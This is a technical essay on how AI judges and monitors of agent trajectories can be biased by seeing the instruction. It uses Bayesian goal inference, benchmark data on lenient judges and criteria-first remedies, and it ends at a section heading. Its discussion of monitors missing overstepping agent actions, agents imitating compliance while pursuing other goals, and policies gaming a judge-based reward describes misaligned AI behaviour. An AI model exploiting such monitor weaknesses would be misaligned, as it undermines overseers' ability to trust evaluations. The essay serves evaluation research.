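# Instruction anchoring in foundation-model judges of agent trajectories

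## What a judge of agent behavior is asked to do

Instruction anchoring is a suspected error in the automatic evaluation of AI agents. An agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, for example by clicking through a website, typing commands into a terminal or driving a robot arm. Developers often give a recording of the run to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots, and ask it how the run went. The model's input usually includes the user's instruction to the agent. This may bias the model toward concluding that the agent pursued the requested goal, even when the behavior fits other goals just as well.

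A *trajectory* is a record of the observations an agent received and the actions it took, in order. The observations may be screenshots, web page text or camera frames. The *instruction* is the task someone gave the agent, in words or images. A *judge* is a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that reads a trajectory and returns a verdict, a score or a description.

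Many papers say "verifier" instead of "judge". *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a trajectory paired with a task and returns a number, optionally with comments in words or images. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation V(g, τ), where g is the user's goal in plain language and τ is the trajectory. Both definitions make the instruction one of the judge's two inputs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the task as the first element of the trajectory. Keeping the two separate is better because it makes it possible to ask how a judge would evaluate the trajectory alone.

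### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmarks use judges to score agents because the alternative is writing a program for each task to check whether the phone or computer ended up in the right state. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by smartphone agents, had people label each one a success or a failure, and tested six judging methods on each of five models. The best of the 30 combinations agreed with the human labels on 90.9% of runs. They warn that a judge that gets even 10 to 15% of runs wrong can substantially change the ranking of agents, and 27 of the 30 combinations were wrong on more than 10%.

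Judges also select which runs a new model is trained on. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a family of web-browsing agents on a stronger model's runs, keeping only those that passed three verifiers, which checked correctness, efficiency and whether the agent had deferred to the user where it should. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the judge's verdict can itself be the reward. The model then learns to do more of whatever the judge approves, including behavior the judge approves by mistake.

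Other judges work during the run. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, auto mode sends the agent's riskier actions to a classifier before they take effect. The classifier "decides whether the action matches what you asked for", according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole trajectory of a long-running model and can pause the session.

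### Three questions about one run

A judge can answer three different questions about the same recording. It can assess whether the run satisfied the instruction, what the run brought about regardless of what anyone wanted (the *accomplished outcome*), and what the agent was trying to do, whether or not it succeeded or anyone had asked for it (the *intended goal*). Roughly, an agent is trying to reach a goal if its behavior would adjust to keep that goal within reach, a definition that requires no theory of machine minds. For example, a robot that is trying to fill a bowl will follow the bowl if someone slides it to the left.

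Even in routine cases, a session can end with the instruction satisfied without having done what the instruction asked. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, asked people to write down the goal behind recorded sessions on phones and websites. Some phone tasks were already complete before the session began. For example, if the task is "Turn WiFi on" and the phone's WiFi is already on, the instruction is satisfied at the end, but the session has only opened a settings page. The user meant to turn the WiFi on, but annotators who saw only the session inferred something more general, such as "Show WiFi settings".

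Judges are mostly asked whether a trajectory satisfies the instruction. The prompt printed in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, gives the instruction and then the trajectory, and asks whether the trajectory completes the instruction. It also tells the judge to consider whether the run achieves "the intended goal", which evidently means the instruction. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge receives the task goal and is asked to report on success, side effects, optimality and looping, but not on what the agent was trying to do.

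Rosset and colleagues score how well the agent executed the task separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full marks for execution and still fail on outcome. Both scores measure the run against the instruction. But their system also checks separately for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, which captures part of what the agent did that the instruction never mentioned.

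*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) comes closer to identifying the intended goal. Its judge labels which subgoal each step targets and, separately, whether the step completed it. But these are all subgoals of the assigned task, so the judge can hardly detect that the agent was doing something else altogether. OpenAI frames the question without this restriction, saying that oversight of long runs must address "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

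### Why one trajectory rarely fixes one goal

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The instruction was "put the green container in the bowl". At first the robot always failed, but in different ways. In one run it put the tape in the bowl, and in another it moved the green container toward the bowl. Their method gives each failed run a new instruction that describes what the robot achieved, then trains the model on the run with that instruction. Suppose that in the run with the container, the arm stops short of the bowl.

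The run did not satisfy the instruction. It accomplished a change of place: the container is now nearer the bowl. As for what the robot was trying to do, the movement fits at least these goals:

- Putting the container in the bowl. The attempt failed because the grip slipped or the time ran out. Xu and colleagues cut each run off after 30 seconds, so a stop need not mean that the robot had finished.
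- Setting the container down beside the bowl. In that case the attempt succeeded, and it was an attempt at something nobody had asked for.
- Taking the container somewhere else, with the bowl on the way. The robot had already learned nine tasks from demonstrations, and three of them involve this container: putting it in front of the camera, in the top drawer or on the bottom rack.
- Clearing the spot where the container stood, to get at another object.
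- Nothing in particular. The gripper bumped the container and it slid.

Better footage would narrow the list, but not to a single possibility. A gripper that opens gently suggests a deliberate placement, and a container that tips over suggests an accident. Even then, a robot trying to put the container beside the bowl and one trying to put it in the bowl may move identically until the last moment, and the recording may end before that.

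The instruction also doesn't establish what the robot was trying to do. Before the reinforcement learning, this robot often grasped the tape regardless of its instruction. A judge that assumed the robot was pursuing its instruction would have had to conclude that it mistook the tape for the container in those runs. That may be correct, but the robot may instead have simply learned to reach for the tape on that table.

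Berkovitch and colleagues assume that every session fulfilled the user's goal, but still find that one session can fit several goals, mostly because goals can be more or less general. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or any restaurant in the area. The paper defines goal A as *satisfying* goal B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfills A would also fulfill B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but not the other way round. A run that fulfills a specific goal therefore also fulfills every more general version of it, and the recording alone cannot show which one the user had in mind.

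Once the judge again allows for failure, the candidate goals include every goal that the run might have been a botched or interrupted attempt at. Almost the only limit on them is how odd a mistake the judge is willing to assume.

### Why judges see the instruction

With so many candidates, it is natural to tell the judge what the agent was supposed to do. A judge needs the instruction to decide whether a run satisfied it. All six methods that Wang and colleagues tested take the instruction as input, and the human annotators who supplied the correct labels read it too. That is appropriate when the label is success or failure. If the same annotators had also written down what each agent was trying to do, the instruction could have biased their answers in the same way that one would want to detect in the model.

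Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also gives a practical reason. It describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The engineers also tried a variant that received only the actions. This variant missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Whether an action such as deleting a folder is harmful or routine depends on what the user requested.

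The version they kept errs in the other direction, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered, such as taking a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. The cases are few and concern what a user permitted rather than what an agent intended, but they show a judge stretching a request to fit the agent's behavior.

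An *informed judge* sees the instruction before or while it reads the trajectory. In *blind goal inference*, the judge instead infers the goal from the trajectory alone, and someone then compares its answer with the instruction.

### Instruction anchoring and its neighbors

*Instruction anchoring* occurs when the instruction influences a judge's reading of a trajectory more than the evidence warrants. Some influence is warranted because agents mostly attempt what people tell them to do, so a sensible reader of the container run should lean toward "failed attempt at the bowl" on learning the instruction. The lean becomes anchoring when the judge reports that the grip slipped although the video shows the gripper opening, or when it is certain that the bowl was the target and never considers the rack. Suppose the same judge reads the same recording twice, once with the instruction to put the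 container in the bowl and once with the instruction to put it beside the bowl. The two accounts can reasonably differ somewhat, but they should not confidently contradict each other about what the gripper did.

The terms *confirmation bias* and *anchoring* come from experiments on people. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them test other triples to find it. Most tested triples that fitted the rule they already had in mind, rather than triples that might disprove it. *Confirmation bias* came to mean seeking or weighing evidence in ways that favor a hypothesis one already holds. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularized *anchoring*. In 1974 they described spinning a rigged wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped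 at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

Researchers have borrowed both terms for related effects in model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measures "label anchoring", the pull of a stated label on a judge's decision. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, use "confirmation bias" for the effect on a judge of a false note that an expert has already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. An instruction differs from these cues because it contains no claim about how the run went.

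Leniency is the fault most easily confused with instruction anchoring. A lenient judge may have a high *true positive rate*, the share of real successes it approves, but it has a low *true negative rate*, the share of real failures it rejects. Andrade and colleagues measured this tendency to approve flawed behavior and named it *agreement bias*. Leniency biases the verdict toward approval, whereas anchoring biases the description of the behavior toward the instruction and can leave the verdict correct. For example, a judge that describes the container run as a botched attempt at the bowl correctly returns "failure", but is wrong about the goal if the arm was on its way to the rack. Seeing the instruction also doesn't make every judge lenient. Among the informed judges of Wang and colleagues, one underlying model erred mainly by passing failures and another mainly by failing successes.

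A judge may also favor its own outputs. Brown and colleagues report a possible sign of this self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which abandoned its correct verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7 did on two datasets whose runs Sonnet 4.6 had generated. Changing the model behind the agent while keeping the instruction fixed would separate self-preference from anchoring. Self-preference cannot fully explain agreement bias, because Andrade and colleagues also found that bias when the agents ran on different models from the judge.

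Finally, a judge may misread the images. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 16 fairly sharp screenshots per run, it reached 91.2% accuracy, but with 192 very coarse ones, at about the same cost, its accuracy fell to 86.6%. Berkovitch and colleagues also found that models described details that were not on the screen. Sharper images should fix these errors but not anchoring, though in practice the two probably reinforce each other. For example, a judge that cannot tell whether the gripper opened or slipped may assume whatever the instruction leads it to expect.

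## When the instruction is good evidence about the goal and when it distorts

A judge that learns the instruction should usually revise its view of what the agent was trying to do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the size of the revision. With g for a candidate goal, τ for the trajectory and i for the instruction:

P(g | τ, i) ∝ P(τ | g) × P(g | i)

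The *prior*, P(g | i), is the probability of the goal given the instruction, before the judge has seen any of the run. The *likelihood*, P(τ | g), is the probability that an agent with goal g would produce the behavior τ. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal and scaling the results to sum to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal given both the instruction and the run.

The likelihood P(τ | g) omits the instruction i because it assumes that, given the goal, the instruction has no further effect on behavior. A robot arm heading for the rack should move the same way whether someone sent it there or it misunderstood a request about the bowl. This assumption is mostly reasonable, but it fails for an agent that has its own goal, knows what the user asked for and imitates compliance, because the instruction affects how the agent pursues that goal. The judge then needs P(τ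 | g, i), and the recording provides much less evidence about the goal.

### Where the likelihood comes from

Cognitive scientists call this kind of inference inverse planning. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze toward one of three marked places, and paused each animation to ask how likely each place was to be the goal. Their model uses a planner to compute the likelihood. It finds the shortest route to each place and assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes the shorter way. On some paths, the shortest routes to two of the places were the same up to an obstacle. People rated those two about equally likely until the dot passed the obstacle and stepped toward one of them, and the model's predictions followed the same pattern.

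One parameter in the model sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. A detour counts heavily against a goal when this parameter is high, but when it is low, almost any path fits almost any goal moderately well. A judge that explains a stopped arm with "the grip slipped" is in effect setting it low. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) shows that, by modeling agents that replan as they go, this approach can infer goals accurately even from runs that backtrack or never reach the goal.

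In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modeled goal inference when the observer has an instruction as well as actions. In their small grid world, a person and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four colored gems, and the person opens with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Their formula multiplies a prior over gems by the probability of that request given the plan, and by the probability of each action given the plan. The product of the first two terms is proportional to P(g | i), so this is the formula above. The researchers had 120 people watch the runs, half with the request and half without. With the request, people identified the right gem sooner and with less uncertainty, and the actions resolved most of the remaining ambiguity. The model's inferences correlated with the human ones at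 0.96.

The request was good evidence in that experiment because Ying and colleagues wrote each request to fit the actions, and their model treats the person and the robot as a single agent with one goal. The robot never ignored a request. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) models the two parties separately. Its assistant infers a person's goal from that person's words and actions, and does not count its own actions as evidence about that goal. A judge needs the same separation. An instruction is evidence about what the user wanted, but it is evidence about what the agent wanted only to the extent that the agent understood it and complied. P(g | i) combines these two inferences without distinguishing them.

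### What behavior alone cannot settle

Work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to recover an agent's reward function (the score it is trying to maximize) from its behavior, suggests that a judge can't infer the goal from behavior alone, without the prior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified "degeneracy" as the central difficulty, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Watching the agent in other environments, for example with the bowl moved, can help, but a judge usually has one recording from one environment.

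Incompetent agents make the problem worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since a planner may ignore the reward function. But the result means that the likelihood of a behavior given a reward function is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the planners.

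Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because "the agent pursues this goal competently" is about as simple as "the agent pursues the opposite goal and gets every choice exactly wrong". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent that observation alone cannot supply. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also list the need to assume a model of behavior as one reason the inference is hard.

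A judge needs information beyond the recorded session, and the instruction is easy to obtain and usually informative. In some runs it is almost the only evidence of the goal. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone user whose task is to delete all emails from a certain sender, when the mailbox contains none. The session is about equally likely whether the user meant to delete the emails or only to look for them, so the judge is right to rely on the prior that the instruction provides.

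Berkovitch and colleagues ask models for the most likely goal "as reflected in the dataset distribution", so a judge that can't see the instruction should still draw on its prior about what users generally want.

### A worked example

Suppose the container run described earlier had only two candidate goals, the bowl named in the instruction and the rack. Suppose also that robots given this instruction aim for the bowl 95% of the time, and that this recording is three times as likely if the arm was aiming for the rack as if it was aiming for the bowl.

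The prior odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favor of the bowl. The *likelihood ratio*, P(τ | bowl) divided by P(τ | rack), is 1 to 3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 19 to 3, or a probability of about 0.86. The judge should conclude that the robot was probably trying for the bowl, even though its behavior alone points to the rack. With even priors, the same recording gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25.

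Suppose a judge gives the instruction too much weight and in effect squares the prior odds. They become 361 to 1, and the posterior for the bowl rises to about 0.99. The probability the judge gives the rack falls from about one in seven to less than one in a hundred. The error grows more serious as evidence accumulates. Three independent clues, each three times likelier under the rack, together favor the rack by 27 to 1. After seeing them, a correct judge would give the bowl a probability of 0.41, while the overweighting judge would still give it 0.93.

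| What the recording favors | Even priors | 95% prior | 95% prior, odds squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Rack, 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Rack, 27 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

### Proper use, overweighting and distortion

A judge can also arrive at 0.99 by distorting the likelihood. Suppose it gives the prior its proper weight but, expecting an attempt at the bowl, reports that the grip slipped when the video shows the gripper opening. Given that report, an arm bound for the bowl might seem about six times as likely to produce the recording as an arm with another goal. Multiplying the prior odds of 19 to 1 by 6.3 to 1 gives a probability of 0.99.

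All three judges return the same verdict, that the robot was probably trying to reach the bowl. The judge that used its prior properly made no error, no matter how much the instruction influenced it. The other two are anchored, one because it overweights the prior and the other because it distorts the likelihood. A reader who sees only the verdict and doesn't know the true prior or likelihood can't tell which judge produced it.

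Distortion is the easier error to detect, because the likelihood of a recording under a given goal should not depend on the instruction. A tester can swap the bowl instruction for the rack instruction, as described earlier, and check both of the judge's accounts of the gripper against the log of commands sent to it. If the account changes with the instruction, the judge is distorting. In a subtler distortion, the judge reports the same facts under both instructions but interprets them differently. For example, it might consider an early release normal for an arm heading for the bowl only if someone had requested the bowl. To catch this, the tester can also ask how likely the recording would be under each goal and check that the answers stay the same when the instruction changes.

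Detecting overweighting requires a known prior, which an experimenter can create by giving a robot that reliably does both tasks the bowl instruction in 95% of runs and the rack instruction in the rest. The experimenter tells the judge about this split but not which instruction the robot received in each run. Among runs to which the judge assigns a bowl probability of about 0.86, about 86% should be bowl runs. If the judge describes the recordings correctly but assigns 0.99 to runs of which only 86% are bowl runs, it is overweighting the prior. Repeating the test with an even split should remove this error, because squaring even odds leaves them unchanged, whereas a misreading of the video may well persist.

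Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, provide a template for the measurement. They get a model's prior, likelihood and posterior separately, using a fresh instance of the model each time, and check them against Bayes' rule in logarithms:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

One item concerns whether a speaker's favorite author is Shakespeare or Austen, given that the speaker prefers "social observers". All the models updated too little on the evidence. For the ten models whose slopes Imran and colleagues list, the average update was between 0.30 and 0.48 of what the models' own likelihoods implied. In the container example, a judge that moved 0.4 of the proper distance would end at 0.92 instead of 0.86, so giving the evidence too little weight looks much like giving the prior too much. However, these were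 small pre-trained models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers also suspect that the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were.

Newer models can do the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented protein classes to tell apart, along with the prior and the exact probabilities that governed each measurement. The models' answers were far from the correct posterior without reasoning, but close to it with reasoning switched on. In a harder version, where the likelihood had no exact formula, the models correctly identified that a simulation was needed, but reported simulation results without running one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer once it could execute code.

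If this carries over to judging, overweighting may be the smaller worry with a judge that reasons carefully. But the judge has to estimate for itself, from the video, how likely an arm bound for the bowl would be to stop short, and the instruction can still interfere with that estimate.

Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a tester who wants a likelihood free of the instruction has to ask for it in a separate conversation, where the model's numbers are least consistent. The tester should therefore expect any judge's answers to differ somewhat between the bowl version and the rack version, even without anchoring. To distinguish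 this variation from anchoring, the tester should first repeat the question with the same instruction and see how much the answer changes.

The likelihood can also come from a source other than the judge. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests models' beliefs about an opponent's hidden card and uses the opponent model's own action probabilities as the likelihood. If the judged agent is a language model whose action probabilities are available, a tester could replay the run under each candidate instruction and compute how probable the recorded actions were. This measures how probable the actions are given an instruction, not given a goal, so it works only to the extent that the agent follows instructions.

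A simpler precaution is to keep description and interpretation separate. When Cohen and colleagues asked a small model to summarize each step of a session, it kept adding guesses about what the user wanted. They gave it a separate field for "speculative intent" and discarded that field before the next stage. The guesses could have distorted the description in the same way anchoring does, although this was not anchoring because no instruction was involved.

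### Why a correct posterior can be a poor reward

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes, and a developer uses its posterior as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach the robot to pursue what it is told. Training favors runs that score higher than others, so the differences between scores matter. With a 95% prior, a run that fits both goals equally well scores 0.95 and one that points to the rack scores 0.86, a gap of 0.09. With even priors, the scores are 0.50 and 0.25, a gap of 0.25. The 95% prior therefore shrinks the gap to about a third, and the ambiguous run gets nearly the full reward mostly because of the instruction.

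If all the runs share one prior and the judge reports its probabilities precisely, the order of the runs doesn't change and rescaling can restore the gap between them. But rescaling can't recover information that a cutoff has discarded, so a judge that passes every run above 0.5 still passes both of these. Rescaling also enlarges any noise introduced when the judge reports its probability as a number.

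When runs have different instructions, the scores can even rank them in the wrong order. For example, if robots attempt a second task only half the time when told to, a run whose behavior favors the instructed goal 3 to 1 scores 0.75. The container run scores higher, at 0.86, even though its behavior is evidence against the instructed goal.

The likelihood ratio avoids this because it does not depend on the priors. It is 1 for the ambiguous run, 1/3 for the run that points to the rack, and 3 for the good run on the second task. A developer who knows the judge's prior can recover the ratio by subtracting the log prior odds from the log posterior odds, as in the equation above.

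With more than one rival goal, the denominator of the ratio becomes an average over the rivals, weighted by how probable each one is, so the ratio again depends partly on the prior. Fixing the rivals and their weights beforehand, as a test against decoy instructions does, keeps the comparison the same for every run. The ratio also measures only how strongly the behavior indicates a goal. An arm that heads straight for the bowl and drops the container on the floor would score very well, so the developer still needs to check the outcome separately. A robot trained on this ratio might also learn exaggerated movements that signal its goal.

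### When compliance is the question

The 95% usually comes from assuming that agents try to do what people tell them. That assumption is reasonable when interpreting one odd run by a well-tested agent, but it is circular when the aim is to find out whether the agent complies.

Suppose a robot follows its instruction in half of its runs and goes for the rack in the others. Suppose also that the recording favors the robot's real goal 3 to 1 in three quarters of runs and the wrong goal 3 to 1 in the rest. A judge with a 95% prior on compliance gives each run a compliance probability of either 0.98 or 0.86. The average is 0.92, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the judge classifies every run as compliant. The same judge would be right on average about a robot that complied in 95% of runs. It calculates correctly in both cases, but its prior is wrong for the first robot, and nothing in how it works would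 reveal this.

We can estimate how often the robot complied from the likelihood ratios. If it always complied, they would favor the bowl in three quarters of the recordings, and if it never did, in one quarter. They favor the bowl in half, so the robot complied about half the time.

Xu and colleagues' tape-grasping robot shows that a wrong prior of this kind is plausible. Training also changes the agent, so a compliance rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. If the rate came from judges that had seen the instruction, it already reflects their assumption that the agent complied.

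Leaving out the prior also has drawbacks. Suppose one run in a thousand departs from its instruction and the recordings are as informative as before. A monitor that pauses every run whose behavior favors another goal 3 to 1 would interrupt about 250 compliant runs per thousand and have a three-in-four chance of catching the one that departs. To decide whether to pause a run, a monitor needs to know the base rate and how harmful each kind of mistake is, but an evaluation meant to measure the base rate can't assume it in advance.

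## How often judges approve failed runs, and what writing criteria first changes

Researchers have mostly tested the verdicts of informed judges, and many judges approve a large share of failed runs. In the most detailed study, Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop programs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialized in operating graphical interfaces, succeeded on 22% of the desktop tasks.

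Each judge received the instruction, followed by the screenshots and actions in order, but not the agent's written explanations. It chose "success", "partial success" or "failure", and the last two counted as rejections. The prompt told it not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong. The researchers tested 28 wordings of the scale and models from at least 13 families.

The correct answers came from the benchmarks' own scripts, which check the result with privileged access to the website or computer. Some of the VisualWebArena scripts required steps that the instruction never mentioned, so they were repaired first. On a separate set of runs with human labels, the original scripts accepted only 58% of the runs labeled as successes. The repaired scripts accepted 92% and rejected every run labeled as a failure.

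Besides the true positive and true negative rates, the study reports a bias score. Let r̂ be the judge's verdict on a run and r* the script's, each 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and let d = r̂ − r*. Over n runs:

bias = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

A wrongly approved run adds 1 to the sum and a wrongly rejected run subtracts 1. The score is therefore the share of all runs the judge wrongly approves minus the share it wrongly rejects. A judge that makes both mistakes equally often scores zero, however many it makes. A second measure, distance skewness, compares every pair of runs:

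dSkew = 1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σ|dᵢ + dⱼ|

When verdicts are 0 or 1, this measure grows with the square of the gap between the two kinds of error, so it shows how lopsided the errors are but not which kind is more common.

### How many failures pass

GPT-4.1 Mini approved 96% of successes but rejected only 40% of failures, which gave it a bias of 37 percentage points. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did much better, approving 86% of successes and rejecting 78% of failures, with a bias of 8 points. On VisualWebArena alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 90% of successes and rejected 47% of failures when told to reason step by step before answering. When it could answer only "success" or "failure", it rejected 36% of failures, probably because it could no longer label doubtful runs "partial success".

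If a developer trained a new model on the VisualWebArena runs that this step-by-step judge approves, two in five of the training runs would be failures. Out of every 100 runs, the judge approves about 42 successes and 28 failures. On OSWorld, it rejected a larger share of failures (63%) and approved 97% of successes. But the OSWorld agent succeeded much less often, so more than half of the approved runs would be failures.

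Majority voting barely helps. Taking the most common of eight sampled verdicts per run raised the true negative rate on VisualWebArena from 47% to 48%. Voting removes random errors when the right answer is the most likely one, but on failed runs a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time on average, so there was often no correct majority. If a judge has a 70% chance of calling a particular failed run a success, at least five of its eight verdicts will be wrong about 81% of the time.

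Asking the judge for a confidence score didn't solve the problem either. It gave 74% of runs a score in the top tenth of the scale, so the scores did little to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

Judges often wrote reasons that made a flawed run sound correct. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out. The judge returned "success" and wrote that the agent had added "the cheapest deodorant", although nothing in the run showed that it was the cheapest.

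In another run, the agent was supposed to buy the least expensive red blanket and again took the first result. A judge with a different prompt, which included criteria for this kind of task, wrote that the agent "did not explicitly compare the prices" but approved the run because the agent had put a red blanket in the cart. This judge described the behavior correctly and then applied too low a standard, whereas the deodorant judge got the facts wrong. Both verdicts count as false approvals, but only the deodorant verdict looks like instruction anchoring.

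### Writing the criteria before seeing the run

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called *Self-Grounded Verification*. The model first sees the instruction and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. For the deodorant task, it listed steps such as finding the right category, sorting by price, checking the packaging and completing the checkout. It then receives the whole run along with this description and gives a verdict. The prompt includes a warning that the description may contain errors or irrelevant points.

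With i for the instruction and τ for the full trajectory as before, let τ₀ be its opening part, C the rest of the prompt and yₙ the nth token (a word or piece of a word) of the model's output. The two steps are:

k = g( ∏ₙ P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, τ₀, C, i) )

r = h( ∏ₙ P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, τ, C, i, k) )

Each product is the probability of an entire output, generated token by token. The function g selects one output as the description k, and h converts the second output into a verdict r. The only part of the trajectory in the first formula is τ₀, so the judge writes the description before seeing what the agent did next. The instruction i appears in both formulas, so Self-Grounded Verification never hides it from the judge, unlike methods in which a judge reconstructs the instruction from the run.

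The method seems to work because it separates writing the description from giving the verdict. When the judge did both in a single response, with the run already in view, the true negative rate on VisualWebArena rose only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same task into two calls raised it to 67%, and writing a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. The researchers attribute the difference to the model fitting its description to the run when it can already see it.

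Rosset and colleagues encountered the same problem while building their Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents. In early versions, a single call wrote the scoring criteria and applied them. With the agent's run already in its context, the model wrote lenient criteria that the run met. They now generate the criteria from the task alone. They call the problem confirmation bias, but it works in the opposite direction from instruction anchoring, because the agent's behavior changed the judge's interpretation of the task. Writing the criteria first guards against this bias but not against anchoring.

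Judges that are given criteria still approve many failed runs. The prompt in the blanket example included human-written criteria, and the judge's true negative rate on VisualWebArena was 53%. *ARE* (2025), which introduces a platform for testing agents, gave a plain language-model judge criteria for each task and found that it still accepted runs too readily. On 450 human-labeled runs, only 53% of its approvals were correct. Together with its other scores, this implies that it approved about a third of the failures.

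### What the gains cost

Self-Grounded Verification raised the true negative rate of every model tested, usually at some cost in real successes. These figures combine both benchmarks:

| Judge | True positive rate, plain | True negative rate, plain | True positive rate, criteria first | True negative rate, criteria first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
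| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash's true negative rate rose from 47% to 71%, but its true positive rate fell from 90% to 84%. Some of the lost approvals are debatable. In one run, an agent asked to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes bought the first search result without checking the alternatives. The script accepted the purchase, but the criteria-first judge rejected it because nothing showed that the print was the cheapest, so the run counts as a wrongly rejected success. The agent may have bought the right print, but its method was unreliable.

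A judge can also reject more failures by becoming stricter about every run. In one experiment, the researchers sampled eight verdicts per run and used 605 labeled runs to learn what share had to be "success" for a run to pass. On the remaining runs, this raised the true negative rate from 41% to 68% but lowered the true positive rate from 92% to 77%. The criteria-first judge achieved a true negative rate of 71% and a true positive rate of 84% with a single verdict and no labeled runs. Much of agreement bias therefore comes from a cutoff set too low, but writing the criteria first also improves the judge's ability to tell successes from failures.

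The researchers then used the judge to supervise the agent. Whenever the web agent declared itself finished, the judge checked the run and, if it found the task incomplete, sent feedback so the agent could continue. The agent succeeded on 45% of VisualWebArena tasks without a judge, 46% with the plain judge and 54% with the criteria-first judge. The criteria-first setup used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On OSWorld, where the judge checked every five steps, the success rates were 22%, 24% and 27%, respectively.

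The extra rejections did little harm here. The criteria-first judge wrongly rejected a finished run in 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent then turned a success into a failure in only 0.8% of tasks. Part of the gain may come from retrying, since a stricter judge makes the agent try again more often. A comparison with a judge that rejects runs at random equally often would show how much the feedback itself contributes.

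In another test, a simulated robot arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a tool on it. It completed both steps in 12 of 50 runs (24%) without a judge, 8 of 50 (16%) with the plain judge and 16 of 50 (32%) with the criteria-first judge. These numbers are too small to show much.

### Newer judges on the web

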